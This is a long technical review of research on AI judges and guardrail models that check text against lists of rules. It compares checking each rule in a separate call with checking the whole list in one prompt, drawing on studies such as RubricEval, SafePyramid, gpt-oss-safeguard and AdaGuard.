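Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labeling, so its results are less prone to bias. But they could still be biased if presenting a rule alone leads different models to make the same mistake. For example, a judge that can't see the other rules might misread an ambiguous one. If the labeling judges all misread it the same way, the wrong verdict becomes the label, and Qwen is marked correct for repeating it. Pavlou and colleagues make the general point that errors in a reference can raise or lower a test's apparent accuracy, depending on whether the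 test and the reference tend to err on the same cases.

The results for the two subsets fit these concerns:

| Subset | Judge | Written reasoning | Per-rule checking | Bundled checking | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Qwen2.5-32B | no | 79.7% | 66.0% | 13.7 |
| Easy | Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 88.0% | 77.2% | 10.8 |
| Easy | GPT-4.1 | no | 86.5% | 69.1% | 17.5 |
| Easy | GPT-4.1 | yes | 95.7% | 79.8% | 16.0 |
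| Hard | Qwen2.5-32B | no | 51.0% | 49.0% | 2.1 |
| Hard | Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 62.8% | 57.6% | 5.2 |
| Hard | GPT-4.1 | no | 56.0% | 50.5% | 5.5 |
| Hard | GPT-4.1 | yes | 63.2% | 59.0% | 4.2 |

The advantage of per-rule checking is two to seven times as large on Easy judgments as on Hard ones. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 gained more than Qwen from per-rule checking on Easy judgments, where GPT-4.1's own verdicts had helped to set the labels, but not on Hard ones. The Hard subset is also a fairer comparison of the two modes, because it contains cases on which the judges had disagreed in both. The difference of 4 to 5 points on Hard judgments with reasoning may therefore be closer to the real effect on contentious rules.

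A large real loss from bundling could also produce this pattern. Hard judgments push every score towards 50%, which leaves less room for any difference to show, so the loss would be visible only where the judges do better than guessing. Without reasoning, three of the four Hard scores are within about a point of guessing.

Bundled checking did better than single-item checking in some parts of the Hard subset. With reasoning, it did better on system instructions for both Qwen (64% against 58%) and GPT-4.1 (67% against 63%). It also did better for GPT-4.1 on compositional instructions, by about five points. These results suggest that checking rules together doesn't always interfere with the verdicts, though each rests on only part of the sample.

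### What the human check can settle

Pan and colleagues compared 160 of their labels with human verdicts and found 85% agreement, or 24 disagreements. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate could be from about 79% to 90%. The labels are clearly informative, but whether they are accurate enough to support a difference of 7 to 12 points depends on which mode the wrong labels favor.

If the label errors are unrelated to whether the judge checks items together or one at a time, they shrink the measured difference, so the real loss from bundling is larger. With 15% of labels wrong, a measured difference of 7.5 points would correspond to a real one of about 10.7 (7.5 divided by 0.7). This assumes that the metric is plain accuracy and that label errors are equally common among satisfied and violated rules.

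But if per-rule verdicts match the wrong labels more often than bundled verdicts do, the measured loss is too large. When the two modes disagree on an item with a wrong label, correcting the label makes one verdict wrong and the other right, so the difference between the modes shifts by two verdicts. With 15% of labels wrong, per-rule verdicts would have to match the wrong labels 25 points more often than bundled verdicts do to account for Qwen's whole 7.5-point difference (2 × 15% × 25 = 7.5), and 39 points more often to account for GPT-4.1's 11.7 points.

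A 25-point lean would be large for Qwen, which didn't help produce the labels. A strong lean is more plausible for GPT-4.1, whose original per-rule verdicts matched every Easy label, including the wrong ones. The human check therefore makes it unlikely that bad labels alone explain Qwen's result, but it is much weaker evidence against that explanation for GPT-4.1's.

It doesn't address how the judgments were selected. Even if people had confirmed every label, the benchmark would still consist of cases on which bundled checking had failed at least once. Pan and colleagues also had two people label a separate set of 253 judgments, which they used to choose their labeling judges. Running both modes on that set would avoid relying on labels made by models, but the set was also selected, from cases on which four judges had disagreed. A fairer test would have people label a random sample from all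 the rules and responses, including those on which the judges had agreed.

### Misses and false alarms

The comparison reports only balanced accuracy, so it doesn't show whether bundling caused more misses. Qwen's balanced accuracy fell by 7.5 points, which means that its loss in recall and the rise in its false-alarm rate add up to 15 points. For GPT-4.1, they add up to 23.5 points. Either total could come entirely from extra missed violations, entirely from extra false alarms, or from both. The difference matters in content moderation, where a miss leaves a harmful post up and a false alarm removes a harmless one.

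Another experiment in the same paper provides suggestive evidence that doesn't depend on RubricEval's labels or on the filter. Pan and colleagues had three judges assess Qwen2.5-7B's responses to CFBench, a Chinese instruction-following benchmark, and compared the share of rules each judged satisfied. In bundled checking without reasoning, the shares ranged from 55% for GPT-5.1 to 80% for GPT-4o, with Qwen3-235B in between. In per-rule checking with reasoning, they ranged from 62% to 74%, so the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges fell from 25 points to 12.

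Judges can agree and still be wrong, and these two figures differ in both the mode and the use of reasoning, so we can't attribute the whole difference to splitting the list. With per-rule checking and reasoning, GPT-4o's share of rules passed must have fallen by at least 6 points and GPT-5.1's must have risen by at least 7, because all three judges ended up between 62% and 74%. GPT-5.1 therefore passed fewer rules in the bundled runs, when it should have passed more if bundling simply made judges overlook violations. Assuming the per-rule verdicts with reasoning are closer to the truth, bundled checking without reasoning made GPT-4o too lenient and GPT-5.1 too strict, and only GPT-4o's change looks like a problem of missed violations.

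## Studies of essay scoring and expert grading that split the rubric

The usual argument for judging each criterion in a separate call comes from research on human raters. Raters who form a good general impression of a person or an essay tend to score individual qualities too highly. Psychologists call this the halo effect and trace it to a 1920 paper by Edward Thorndike. Rao and Callison-Burch made separate calls their main method partly to avoid it. They cite Thorndike and Cooper (1981) on human raters, and Stureborg et al. (2024) and Hu et al. (2024), who reported related effects in AI judges.

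A halo could hide the violation in the shop's reply about the torn coat. The reply is polite, apologizes and gives the refund amount, so a judge that has just marked several rules as satisfied may take "the money will arrive by Friday" as more good service and pass it. In a rude reply that breaks most rules, the same tendency would cause false alarms. When violations are rare, most texts that contain one are otherwise good, so a halo would mainly cause misses.

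Separate calls stop one verdict from influencing the next, but each call contains the whole reply, so a general impression of it can still affect every verdict.

Part of the gap that Stureborg and colleagues found between GPT-4 and human experts may reflect the experts' narrow range of scores, a simpler explanation than a halo effect. The experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 for consistency, which can lower the correlation between their coherence and consistency scores. A second experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence of whether earlier scores affect later ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored four qualities in one output, and only the position of coherence changed. Its correlation with the experts' coherence scores was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. Scoring other qualities first seems to have slightly reduced the model's agreement with the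 experts on coherence.

### An audit of halo in essay scorers

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in twelve AI judges, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each judge scored every essay three times, returning scores for five competencies in each call.

The five scores would correlate even without halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's quality (estimated from all the raters together), the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on argument also tends to score it higher than predicted on grammar, the residuals correlate. *Residual halo*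 is the average of these correlations over all pairs of competencies. It averaged 0.264 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

As planned, Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained people who had scored two sets of English essays. The people's residual halo was close to zero on one set, 0.26 on the other, and 0.148 when pooled. The judges' mean exceeded the pooled figure by just over 0.10, the margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the judges and the people had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria.

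Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to the judges and humans together. This reversed the earlier result, with the judges now typically showing less halo than the humans. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the second, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained humans, but considers the question unresolved because this check was exploratory and came after the first result was known.

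When the model included the judges, the human raters' figures rose from 0–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. A value such as 0.264 therefore means little outside the model that produced it, and we can't compare it with a value from another study.

Even if AI judges have no more halo than people, they may still have enough to make them miss violations. Sunkavalli also tested the usual remedy, which is to score each competency in a separate call. When six of the cheaper judges scored 125 of the Portuguese essays this way, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop for five of the six. The remaining halo could come from the judge's impression of the whole essay.

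Sunkavalli doesn't report whether the scores from separate calls were more accurate, and less halo doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. The human reference scores for the Portuguese essays had a residual halo of 0.48, higher than all but one of the judges, so a judge that became better at telling the competencies apart could agree less with those scores.

### Essays and yes-or-no questions scored both ways

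*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely AI judges agree with people. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored the same criteria both in one call ("batch" in the paper) and in separate calls. The texts were student essays from three writing tasks and 250 model responses from InfoBench, an instruction-following benchmark. On InfoBench, the judge answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether every chapter in a list has a description, so this part of the study is close to rule checking.

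The measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the judge and the human graders order every pair the same way and about 0 if the judge's order is unrelated to theirs. The essay rows in the table are simple averages over the criteria.

| Texts | GPT-4o, separate calls | GPT-4o, one call | Llama, separate calls | Llama, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays (5 criteria) | 0.449 | 0.439 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
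| Responses to a story (4 criteria) | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.643 |
| Responses to an excerpt (4 criteria) | 0.575 | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.573 |
| InfoBench (yes-or-no questions) | 0.464 | 0.167 | 0.445 | 0.166 |

Splitting the essay rubric made almost no difference on average for GPT-4o. On the persuasive essays, agreement on the ideas criterion was 0.474 with separate calls and 0.464 with one call. Splitting raised agreement more on organization (from 0.448 to 0.497) but lowered it on conventions, which covers spelling and grammar (from 0.388 to 0.362). Across all thirteen criteria, separate calls were significantly better on six and the single call on four. Llama benefited more consistently, with separate calls significantly better on eleven criteria and the single call on none.

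Other changes to the prompt could matter more than splitting. When Huynh and colleagues added background and three scored sample essays to the separate calls, GPT-4o's average agreement on the persuasive essays rose from 0.449 to 0.535. Splitting had raised it by only 0.01. The same additions slightly lowered Llama's average on the same essays.

The result for InfoBench is very different, and the paper's appendix gives even lower figures for GPT-4o. On the 13% of the InfoBench data where all three human annotators agreed, the figures are 0.299 with separate calls and 0.078 with one call. On the other 87%, they are 0.251 and 0.028. The gap is about 0.22 in both groups, so disagreement among the annotators doesn't explain it. Both separate-call figures are also well below the 0.464 for the whole dataset, which is hard to get just by splitting the same answers into two groups. The main figures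 are therefore safer to use.

Huynh and colleagues found that answers given in one call were heavily skewed towards "yes", whereas those from separate calls were distributed more like the human answers. On InfoBench, "yes" means that the response meets the requirement, so this skew would cause missed violations. The skew is more direct evidence that bundling hides violations than RubricEval's balanced accuracy, which can't separate misses from false alarms. But Huynh and colleagues don't report how many violations either method missed.

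The answer format may explain why performance dropped so much more on InfoBench than on the essays. Most requirements in a typical list are satisfied, so the judge soon has a run of "yes" answers in its context, and language models tend to continue patterns. Essay scores vary more, so there is less of a pattern to continue. Huynh and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, in which an early judgment influences later ones, but they didn't test either explanation.

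The size of the drop should also be treated with caution. Two models fell to almost the same value, and their agreement with each other fell from 0.674 to 0.193. If both had become more lenient but still ranked the responses sensibly, they should have kept agreeing with each other, so most of the remaining variation in their answers looks like noise. Part of the loss may come from this particular prompt, or from how Huynh and colleagues calculated scores from the probabilities the models gave to each answer.

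### RAND's comparison of grading methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, recommends keeping the rubric whole. The researchers tested five ways of grading with five models and found that putting the whole rubric in one prompt and asking for one score was generally the most accurate. They report that this "single-rubric" method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. They measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale.

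The baselines for that reduction were weaker models that also received the whole rubric in one prompt, so the comparison isn't between a whole rubric and a split one. The 9-point gain is over GPT-4.1 nano, on records of AI agents ordering DNA through a supplier's software. The gains of 21 to 25 points are over Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, on HarmBench, a benchmark of responses to harmful requests. These differences mostly reflect newer or larger models grading better.

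Dev and colleagues tested a method called "criteria decomposition", in which OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote each rubric as criteria and subcriteria, each with its own scale. An optimization procedure then used synthetic examples to choose their weights, and the weighted scores produced the total. In the published version of the essay rubric, structure and coherence has 49% of the weight and use of evidence has 15%.

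On 235 school essays, the five models' errors ranged from 11.9% to 13.6% with the single rubric and from 13.6% to 18.0% with the decomposed one. On HarmBench, they ranged from 9.8% to 14.6% with the single rubric and from 19.6% to 38.7% with the decomposed one. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the synthetic examples too closely. Averaging may also have contributed, because a weighted average of nine subscores seldom reaches either end of the scale. This would add error if most responses were clear refusals or full compliance.

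The experts had scored the essays as a whole, and o4-mini divided the rubric afterwards. Criteria decomposition is therefore a different way of reaching an overall score. The poor result is weak evidence about checking a company's ten rules, which are already separate and each need their own verdict.

Another of the five methods, "list-of-items", does use per-rule checking. The judge receives one item per call and answers 0 or 1, and these answers are added up to give the score. Dev and colleagues used it on the agent records and on 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with a list of 1 to 22 items. The table shows the errors.

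| Judge | Biology, one score in one call | Biology, one call per item | Agent records, one score in one call | Agent records, one call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

On the biology answers, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with several criteria in one prompt. With only 48 answers, just the 11-point gain for Claude 3.5 Haiku can be distinguished from noise. On the agent records, the single call was more accurate for all five models.

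Even this comparison doesn't show whether bundled checking causes misses, because the single call returned only a total, with no verdict on each item, and a total can be correct when individual verdicts are wrong. If an answer contains four of five required facts, a judge that misses one of them and wrongly credits the absent fifth still returns the correct total of four, despite getting two verdicts wrong.

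The same problem affects another of the study's findings, that the error of the list-of-items method fell as the lists grew longer. Suppose a judge gets each item wrong 10% of the time, and its errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. The typical error in the total, as a share of a list of *n* items, is then

√(0.1 / *n*)

This is about 14% for five items and 7% for twenty, although the judge is no better on any item. Its errors are just more likely to cancel out over a longer list, which doesn't help a company that must act on each violation.

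### What splitting can lose

A judge that scores one criterion at a time has no information about what the others cover. This may explain part of Huynh and colleagues' results for GPT-4o. On both sets of reading responses, its content scores agreed better with people's when it scored all the criteria in a single call than when it scored content alone (0.696 against 0.673, and 0.652 against 0.610). Content was the first criterion in the list, so no earlier score could have influenced it. But the list also gave language its own score, which may have helped keep weak language from lowering the content score. The pattern didn't hold on the persuasive essays, where agreement on the first criterion, ideas, was slightly better when it was scored alone.

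Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found a clearer disadvantage to splitting the criteria into separate calls. Twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, choosing the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Scores are macro-F1, which weights the three possible answers equally however common they are. When the judges gave only verdicts, separate calls lowered the average score by a negligible 0.2 points. When they also wrote a rationale before each verdict, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and every judge did worse.

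This conflicts with RubricEval, where separate calls with written reasoning gave the best results. A likely reason is that the judges in *PRIMEAPE* had to say which response was better, when people often saw no difference. The human annotators chose a tie in 72% of truthfulness comparisons and 95% of safety comparisons, far more often than the judges did. Adding rationales to separate calls hurt results most on truthfulness (4.6 points), followed by safety (1.7), and made almost no difference on naturalness or overall quality. The rationales were also twice as long in separate calls, and writing at length about truthfulness alone may lead a judge to find a difference that isn't there.

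In rule checking, the equivalent mistake would be a false alarm. A judge asked only whether the shop's reply blames the courier might flag "your parcel was delayed in transit", which it would have passed when checking ten rules at once. If so, splitting the rules would reduce misses partly by making the judge flag more replies overall, whether or not they break a rule.

*PRIMEAPE* may slightly favor the single call, because Mikhailov and colleagues chose the prompts by how well they worked in that mode. They also had only one person label each pair, so they couldn't measure how often people would disagree about a tie.

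Splitting the rubric causes a further problem when the user needs one score or decision for the whole text, because the separate results must be combined. On InfoBench, Huynh and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with people's overall ratings. Agreement was 0.536 when GPT-4o gave an overall rating itself, 0.474 when they used the share of "yes" answers from separate calls, and 0.34 when those answers came from one call. A share of "yes" answers gives every requirement equal weight, while a person may care much more about some than others.

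How grades are combined can matter as much as the grades themselves. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi (2025) had a model grade search results separately on exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, then turned the four grades into one relevance label. The study used these labels to rank search systems and compared the ranking with one based on human labels. With Llama 3 8B on one dataset, the same four grades gave a correlation between the rankings of 0.349 when the model combined them and 0.671 when a fixed formula added them up. A simpler prompt that asked once whether the passage was relevant reached 0.750.

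These figures use a measure that depends on which passages count as relevant at all. On Farzi's main measure, which gives most weight to the top of the search results, both ways of combining the grades scored 0.972. How much harm combining scores does therefore depends on how the scores are used.

Many companies hold back a text if it breaks any rule. False alarms on individual rules then add up, as errors do in exact-match accuracy. If a judge wrongly flags each of ten rules in 5% of compliant texts, the company holds back about 40% of fully compliant texts when these errors are independent, but only 5% when they all fall on the same texts. A halo effect pushes verdicts on the same text in the same direction, so bundled checking may keep this figure down. Separate calls could therefore hold back more compliant texts even if the false-alarm rate for each rule stayed the same.

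## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once

Most of the judges in the studies above are general-purpose models, but OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, specifically to classify text under a written policy. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and it comes in 120b and 20b versions (roughly 120 and 20 billion parameters). OpenAI tested it with several policies in one prompt, so the results look like direct evidence about bundled checking.

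As OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labeled safe or unsafe. It isn't given the policy itself, so a company that changes its policy has to retrain the classifier. In contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy together with the text and writes out its reasoning before it classifies the text. A video-game forum could write its own policy on posts about cheating and apply it without training a model.

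A policy here is usually broader than a single rule. It can define terms, list several kinds of prohibited content and include examples, but still lead to one label for the text.

### What the multi-policy scores mean

In the internal test, the model classified each text under every policy in the prompt, and OpenAI measured exact-match accuracy. The table shows the scores from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The last three columns show the accuracy per policy that each score would imply for prompts with five, ten or twenty policies, assuming errors were independent.

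| Model | All labels right | Per policy, if five | Per policy, if ten | Per policy, if twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 80% | 89% | 94% |

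Safety Reasoner is the internal OpenAI tool that gpt-oss-safeguard is based on. OpenAI trained the two general-purpose gpt-oss models further to make gpt-oss-safeguard. gpt-5-thinking is a larger general-purpose reasoning model.

A fairly accurate judge could still score 46.3%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies were in the prompt, so we can't tell which column applies. The errors also may not be independent. If they aren't, accuracy per policy could be anywhere from 46% to 89% with five policies.

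Even if we knew the number of policies, we couldn't tell whether combining them lowered accuracy, because OpenAI reports no scores for the same policies used one at a time. Suppose there were five, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was 86% accurate on each when it read them together, for an overall score of 46.3%. That score would be the same whether the model is 86% accurate when it reads each policy alone, in which case combining them did no harm, or 95% accurate, in which case combining them lowered its accuracy by nine points per policy.

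OpenAI's results on two public datasets can't serve as the missing baseline. The 120b model scored 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to an open-source chatbot. These are F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flagged texts that are violations, and they come from different texts than the multi-policy test. OpenAI also applied several of its policies to the 2022 dataset, but doesn't say whether it put them in one prompt.

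The test does allow a comparison between models. The clearest difference is that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 14 points higher than gpt-oss-120b. On the public datasets, the specialized model was ahead by only about 2.5 points. The larger gap may not mean that the extra training helps most when there are several policies to apply, because exact-match accuracy magnifies small differences in accuracy on each policy. If errors on different policies are independent, the 14-point gap corresponds to about six points per policy with five policies and three with ten, which isn't far from the gain on the public datasets.

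The smaller differences are less certain. OpenAI calls it especially surprising that the gpt-oss-safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking, given their size, but the 20b model did so by only 0.4 points. OpenAI doesn't say how many texts it used in the test, but with 1,000 texts, each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The internal test may also have favored the specialized models. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on policy-labeling tasks and rewarded it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. If the test used similar policies and labels, the ranking could differ on another company's rules.

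### A later test on policies of about twenty rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) makes a comparison that OpenAI's test lacks. It tested gpt-oss-safeguard with a whole policy in the prompt and with one rule at a time. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The policies average about twenty rules each.

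At the first level, the judge can check each rule independently. Some rules are distractors that share a topic with the conversation but don't apply to what the chatbot did. For example, if a chatbot only discusses location data, a judge that goes by topic alone would wrongly flag it under a rule against recommending that someone publish exact coordinates. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel or tighten another. The third rewrites the policy in invented terms, so the judge can't rely on prior knowledge of safety.

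The judge had to return the set of violated rules when it received the whole policy, but only had to answer yes or no when it checked one rule at a time. The table shows average scores on a measure called RMR. This measure seems more lenient than exact match, since GPT-5.5's exact-match accuracy averages only 34% over the three levels.

| Judge | Whole policy | One rule per call | Difference in points |
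|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.2% | 55.5% | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 23.6% | 52.4% | 28.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 22.5% | 44.5% | 22.0 |

gpt-oss-safeguard-120b nearly matched the much stronger GPT-5.5 when given one rule per call, but scored less than half as much when given the whole policy. Its main weakness on this benchmark is therefore handling a long policy. Although it beat gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's test, it evidently couldn't keep up with newer general-purpose models on long lists of rules.

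The 29-point difference probably overstates the effect of bundling, though, because the per-rule prompts also organized the policy in advance. That made it easier for the judge to find the relevant parts of a long policy. This would help most at the second and third levels, where a judge that overlooks an exception can get the base rule wrong.

The answer format may also have contributed. Zhang, He and colleagues included per-rule checking partly because many specialized guardrail models can't return a set of violated rules. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to label content under a policy, and it may be bad at producing such a set even when it has detected the violations. This format also makes it easy to skip a rule, because the judge writes nothing about the rules it leaves out. Requiring a separate verdict on every rule, but in one call instead of twenty, might recover some of the loss.

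Splitting the policy made little difference to GPT-5.5's results. Given the whole policy, the model identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 54% of cases at the first level, 35% at the second and 13% at the third. If the number of rules in the prompt caused most of its errors, checking the rules one at a time should have helped much more.

### One prompt for each teen safety policy

OpenAI's materials for developers mostly cover one policy at a time. In March 2026, OpenAI released six policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. The policies, listed in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services.

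Each policy in OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* has its own folder and test examples. The instructions tell developers to pick the policy that best matches the risk they want to evaluate and send it with the content. A developer who wants to check a message for all six risks must therefore make six calls or write a combined prompt. Keeping the policies separate doesn't show that OpenAI considers combined prompts less accurate, because separate files are also easier to choose from and edit.

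Developers could use the pack for a simple test of bundling. They could run the graphic violence examples with that policy alone, then with all six policies in the prompt, and score only the verdict on violence both times. Any rise in misses would be the loss from bundling, which OpenAI's internal test can't measure. OpenAI already advises developers to run the matching examples before they release a change to a prompt, and adding five policies is a large change.

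The answer format a developer requests could affect the result. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a tutorial on a personal website that lists OpenAI's developer guide among its references, gives a template for a single policy. The template contains instructions, definitions, descriptions of violating and safe content, and four to six short examples, and the model answers 0 or 1. For several kinds of harm, the tutorial instead has the model return one decision (allow, block or escalate) and a list of the categories that apply. This format doesn't show when the model has overlooked a category either, so a developer who combines the six teen policies could ask for six labels instead.

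The tutorial also describes policy length as a trade-off between coverage and efficiency, and advises developers to experiment. Combining policies makes that trade-off harder, since a prompt with six policies of similar length is about six times as long as a prompt with one.

### Fast classifiers before the reasoning model

OpenAI sends only some content to its reasoning judge, Safety Reasoner, because it is slow and uses a lot of computing power. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total compute. For areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then checks against a detailed taxonomy. In some cases it runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait but OpenAI can still intervene. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, it checks outputs step by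 step and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

A violation that the first classifier misses never reaches Safety Reasoner, so OpenAI uses classifiers with high recall. False alarms do less harm because Safety Reasoner can correct them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages break a policy, and the classifier passes on 98 of them along with 5% of the compliant messages. Safety Reasoner then checks about 5,100 messages instead of 100,000. If it catches 90% of the violations it receives, the whole system catches about 88 of the 100.

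This arrangement reduces the number of extra calls needed for per-rule checking, since the company makes them on only a twentieth of its messages. It could also shorten the prompt, which may not have to include the biology policy once a classifier has marked a message as being about self-harm. OpenAI doesn't say whether it chooses policies this way, and a detailed taxonomy for one area may still contain many categories.

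Sometimes a company doesn't need the second stage. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company with that many examples for a rule that rarely changes could train a classifier for it and take the rule out of the judge's prompt.

Filtering works best when a policy concerns only a small part of the traffic. The shop could have a judge check for promised dates only in replies that mention a refund. But it would have to check every reply for a case number, because leaving the number out is the violation. A simple text search could do that without an AI judge.

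## Guardrail models that receive a list of rules

A guardrail model often has to answer before a chatbot can reply to its user, so checking twenty rules in twenty separate calls is unattractive. Several recent designs keep the whole list of rules in one prompt and change how the model works through it.

The first guardrail models built on language models came with their own lists of rules. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) puts a whole taxonomy of unsafe content in the prompt (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*). In the tests in *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Google's ShieldGemma (2024) output a single token, so a company that wants a verdict on each guideline has to make a separate call for each. Both models learned fixed categories in training and adapt poorly to other rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar,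 Paul and colleagues, 2026) measured an F1 score of 0.14 for a Llama Guard model on random posts from the social network Bluesky, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built on. Giving Llama Guard the platform's full policy didn't close the gap.

### Reasoning only about the difficult policies

Two unrelated guardrail models from autumn 2026 are named AdaGuard. The one from Kazemi Rad and colleagues at the bank Capital One does bundled checking. It receives a user's message and a list of *K* policies, and returns a verdict on each policy.

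It can choose which policies to reason about in detail. It first writes a general analysis of the message, including any request hidden behind an encoding or a role-play. Then it takes the policies in order and labels each one as high or low difficulty for this message. For a high-difficulty policy, it writes out what the policy covers and how the message compares with it before giving a verdict. For a low-difficulty policy, it gives the verdict immediately. A judge of the shop's replies could use the same scheme to confirm the greeting without any reasoning, but reason through whether "the money will arrive by Friday" counts as a promise.

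To teach the model which policies are hard, Kazemi Rad and colleagues had three other models each judge every pair of message and policy 32 times. A pair counted as hard if any of the three gave its most common answer less than 85% of the time. A later training stage compared each verdict the model reached by reasoning with its verdict on the same policy without reasoning. The model earned 1.5 points when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and lost 1.25 when reasoning made a correct one wrong. It earned less for reasoning about an easy policy that it would have judged correctly without reasoning.

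The training also penalizes skipped rules. If the model returns only nine verdicts for ten rules, its completeness score drops from 1.0 to 0.6. A format that lists only the violated rules doesn't have this safeguard.

Operators can also turn reasoning off or require it for every policy. The table compares the three modes for the version with about four billion parameters. The first score comes from policies in categories absent from its training data, and the other columns are averages over six test sets.

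| Mode | F1, unseen policies | F1, all test sets | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 86.6% | 89.3% | 116 | 2.6 |
| Reasoning on hard policies | 88.2% | 90.3% | 669 | 7.5 |
| Reasoning on all policies | 88.2% | 89.7% | 1,069 | 11.6 |

Selective reasoning was as accurate as reasoning about everything and used 37% fewer tokens. But it still used nearly six times as many tokens as no reasoning, for a gain of 1.6 points on the unseen policies. By the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used for, but it also turned about 17% from right to wrong.

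These scores count a message as a violation if it breaks any policy, so the model gets credit for flagging a message under the wrong policy. Selective reasoning had an F1 of 80.1% on the unseen policies when scored policy by policy, with 90.0% on the easy ones and 63.5% on the hard ones. A company that needs to know which policy a message broke should expect scores closer to these lower figures.

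Each message in this test came with 6.6 policies on average. The scores are averages over lists of different lengths, so they don't show whether accuracy falls as *K* grows or whether separate calls would have caught more violations.

### Selecting the relevant rules first

AdaGuard gives a verdict on every rule. Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), which Li, Zhao and Xiao introduced in *LPG* (May 2026), assesses only the rules relevant to the text. It analyzes the intent behind the text, selects the relevant rules, assesses the text against them, and then writes "safe" or, for example, "unsafe, policy 3".

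LPG writes only its final verdict as text. It carries out the first two stages in ten *latent tokens*, internal numerical states that the model feeds back into itself. Li and colleagues trained these states to match those of a model that writes out its reasoning. On one benchmark, written reasoning was 0.9 points more accurate but took almost five times as long.

The table compares LPG with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model, and DynaGuard, an earlier guardrail model that also accepts a list of rules. F1 and time are averages over the two benchmarks.

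| Model | Accuracy, GuardSet-X | Accuracy, DynaBench | F1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 77.9% | 0.75 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 68.2% | 1.30 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0% | 59.5% | 66.3% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.3% | 65.0% | 64.6% | 8.38 |

Most of LPG's lead comes from GuardSet-X, where a single rule decides each case and LPG had trained on similar examples. DynaBench is a better test of long lists because it has an average of 13.8 rules per text and up to 91. LPG beat DynaGuard-8B by only 0.4 points on DynaBench.

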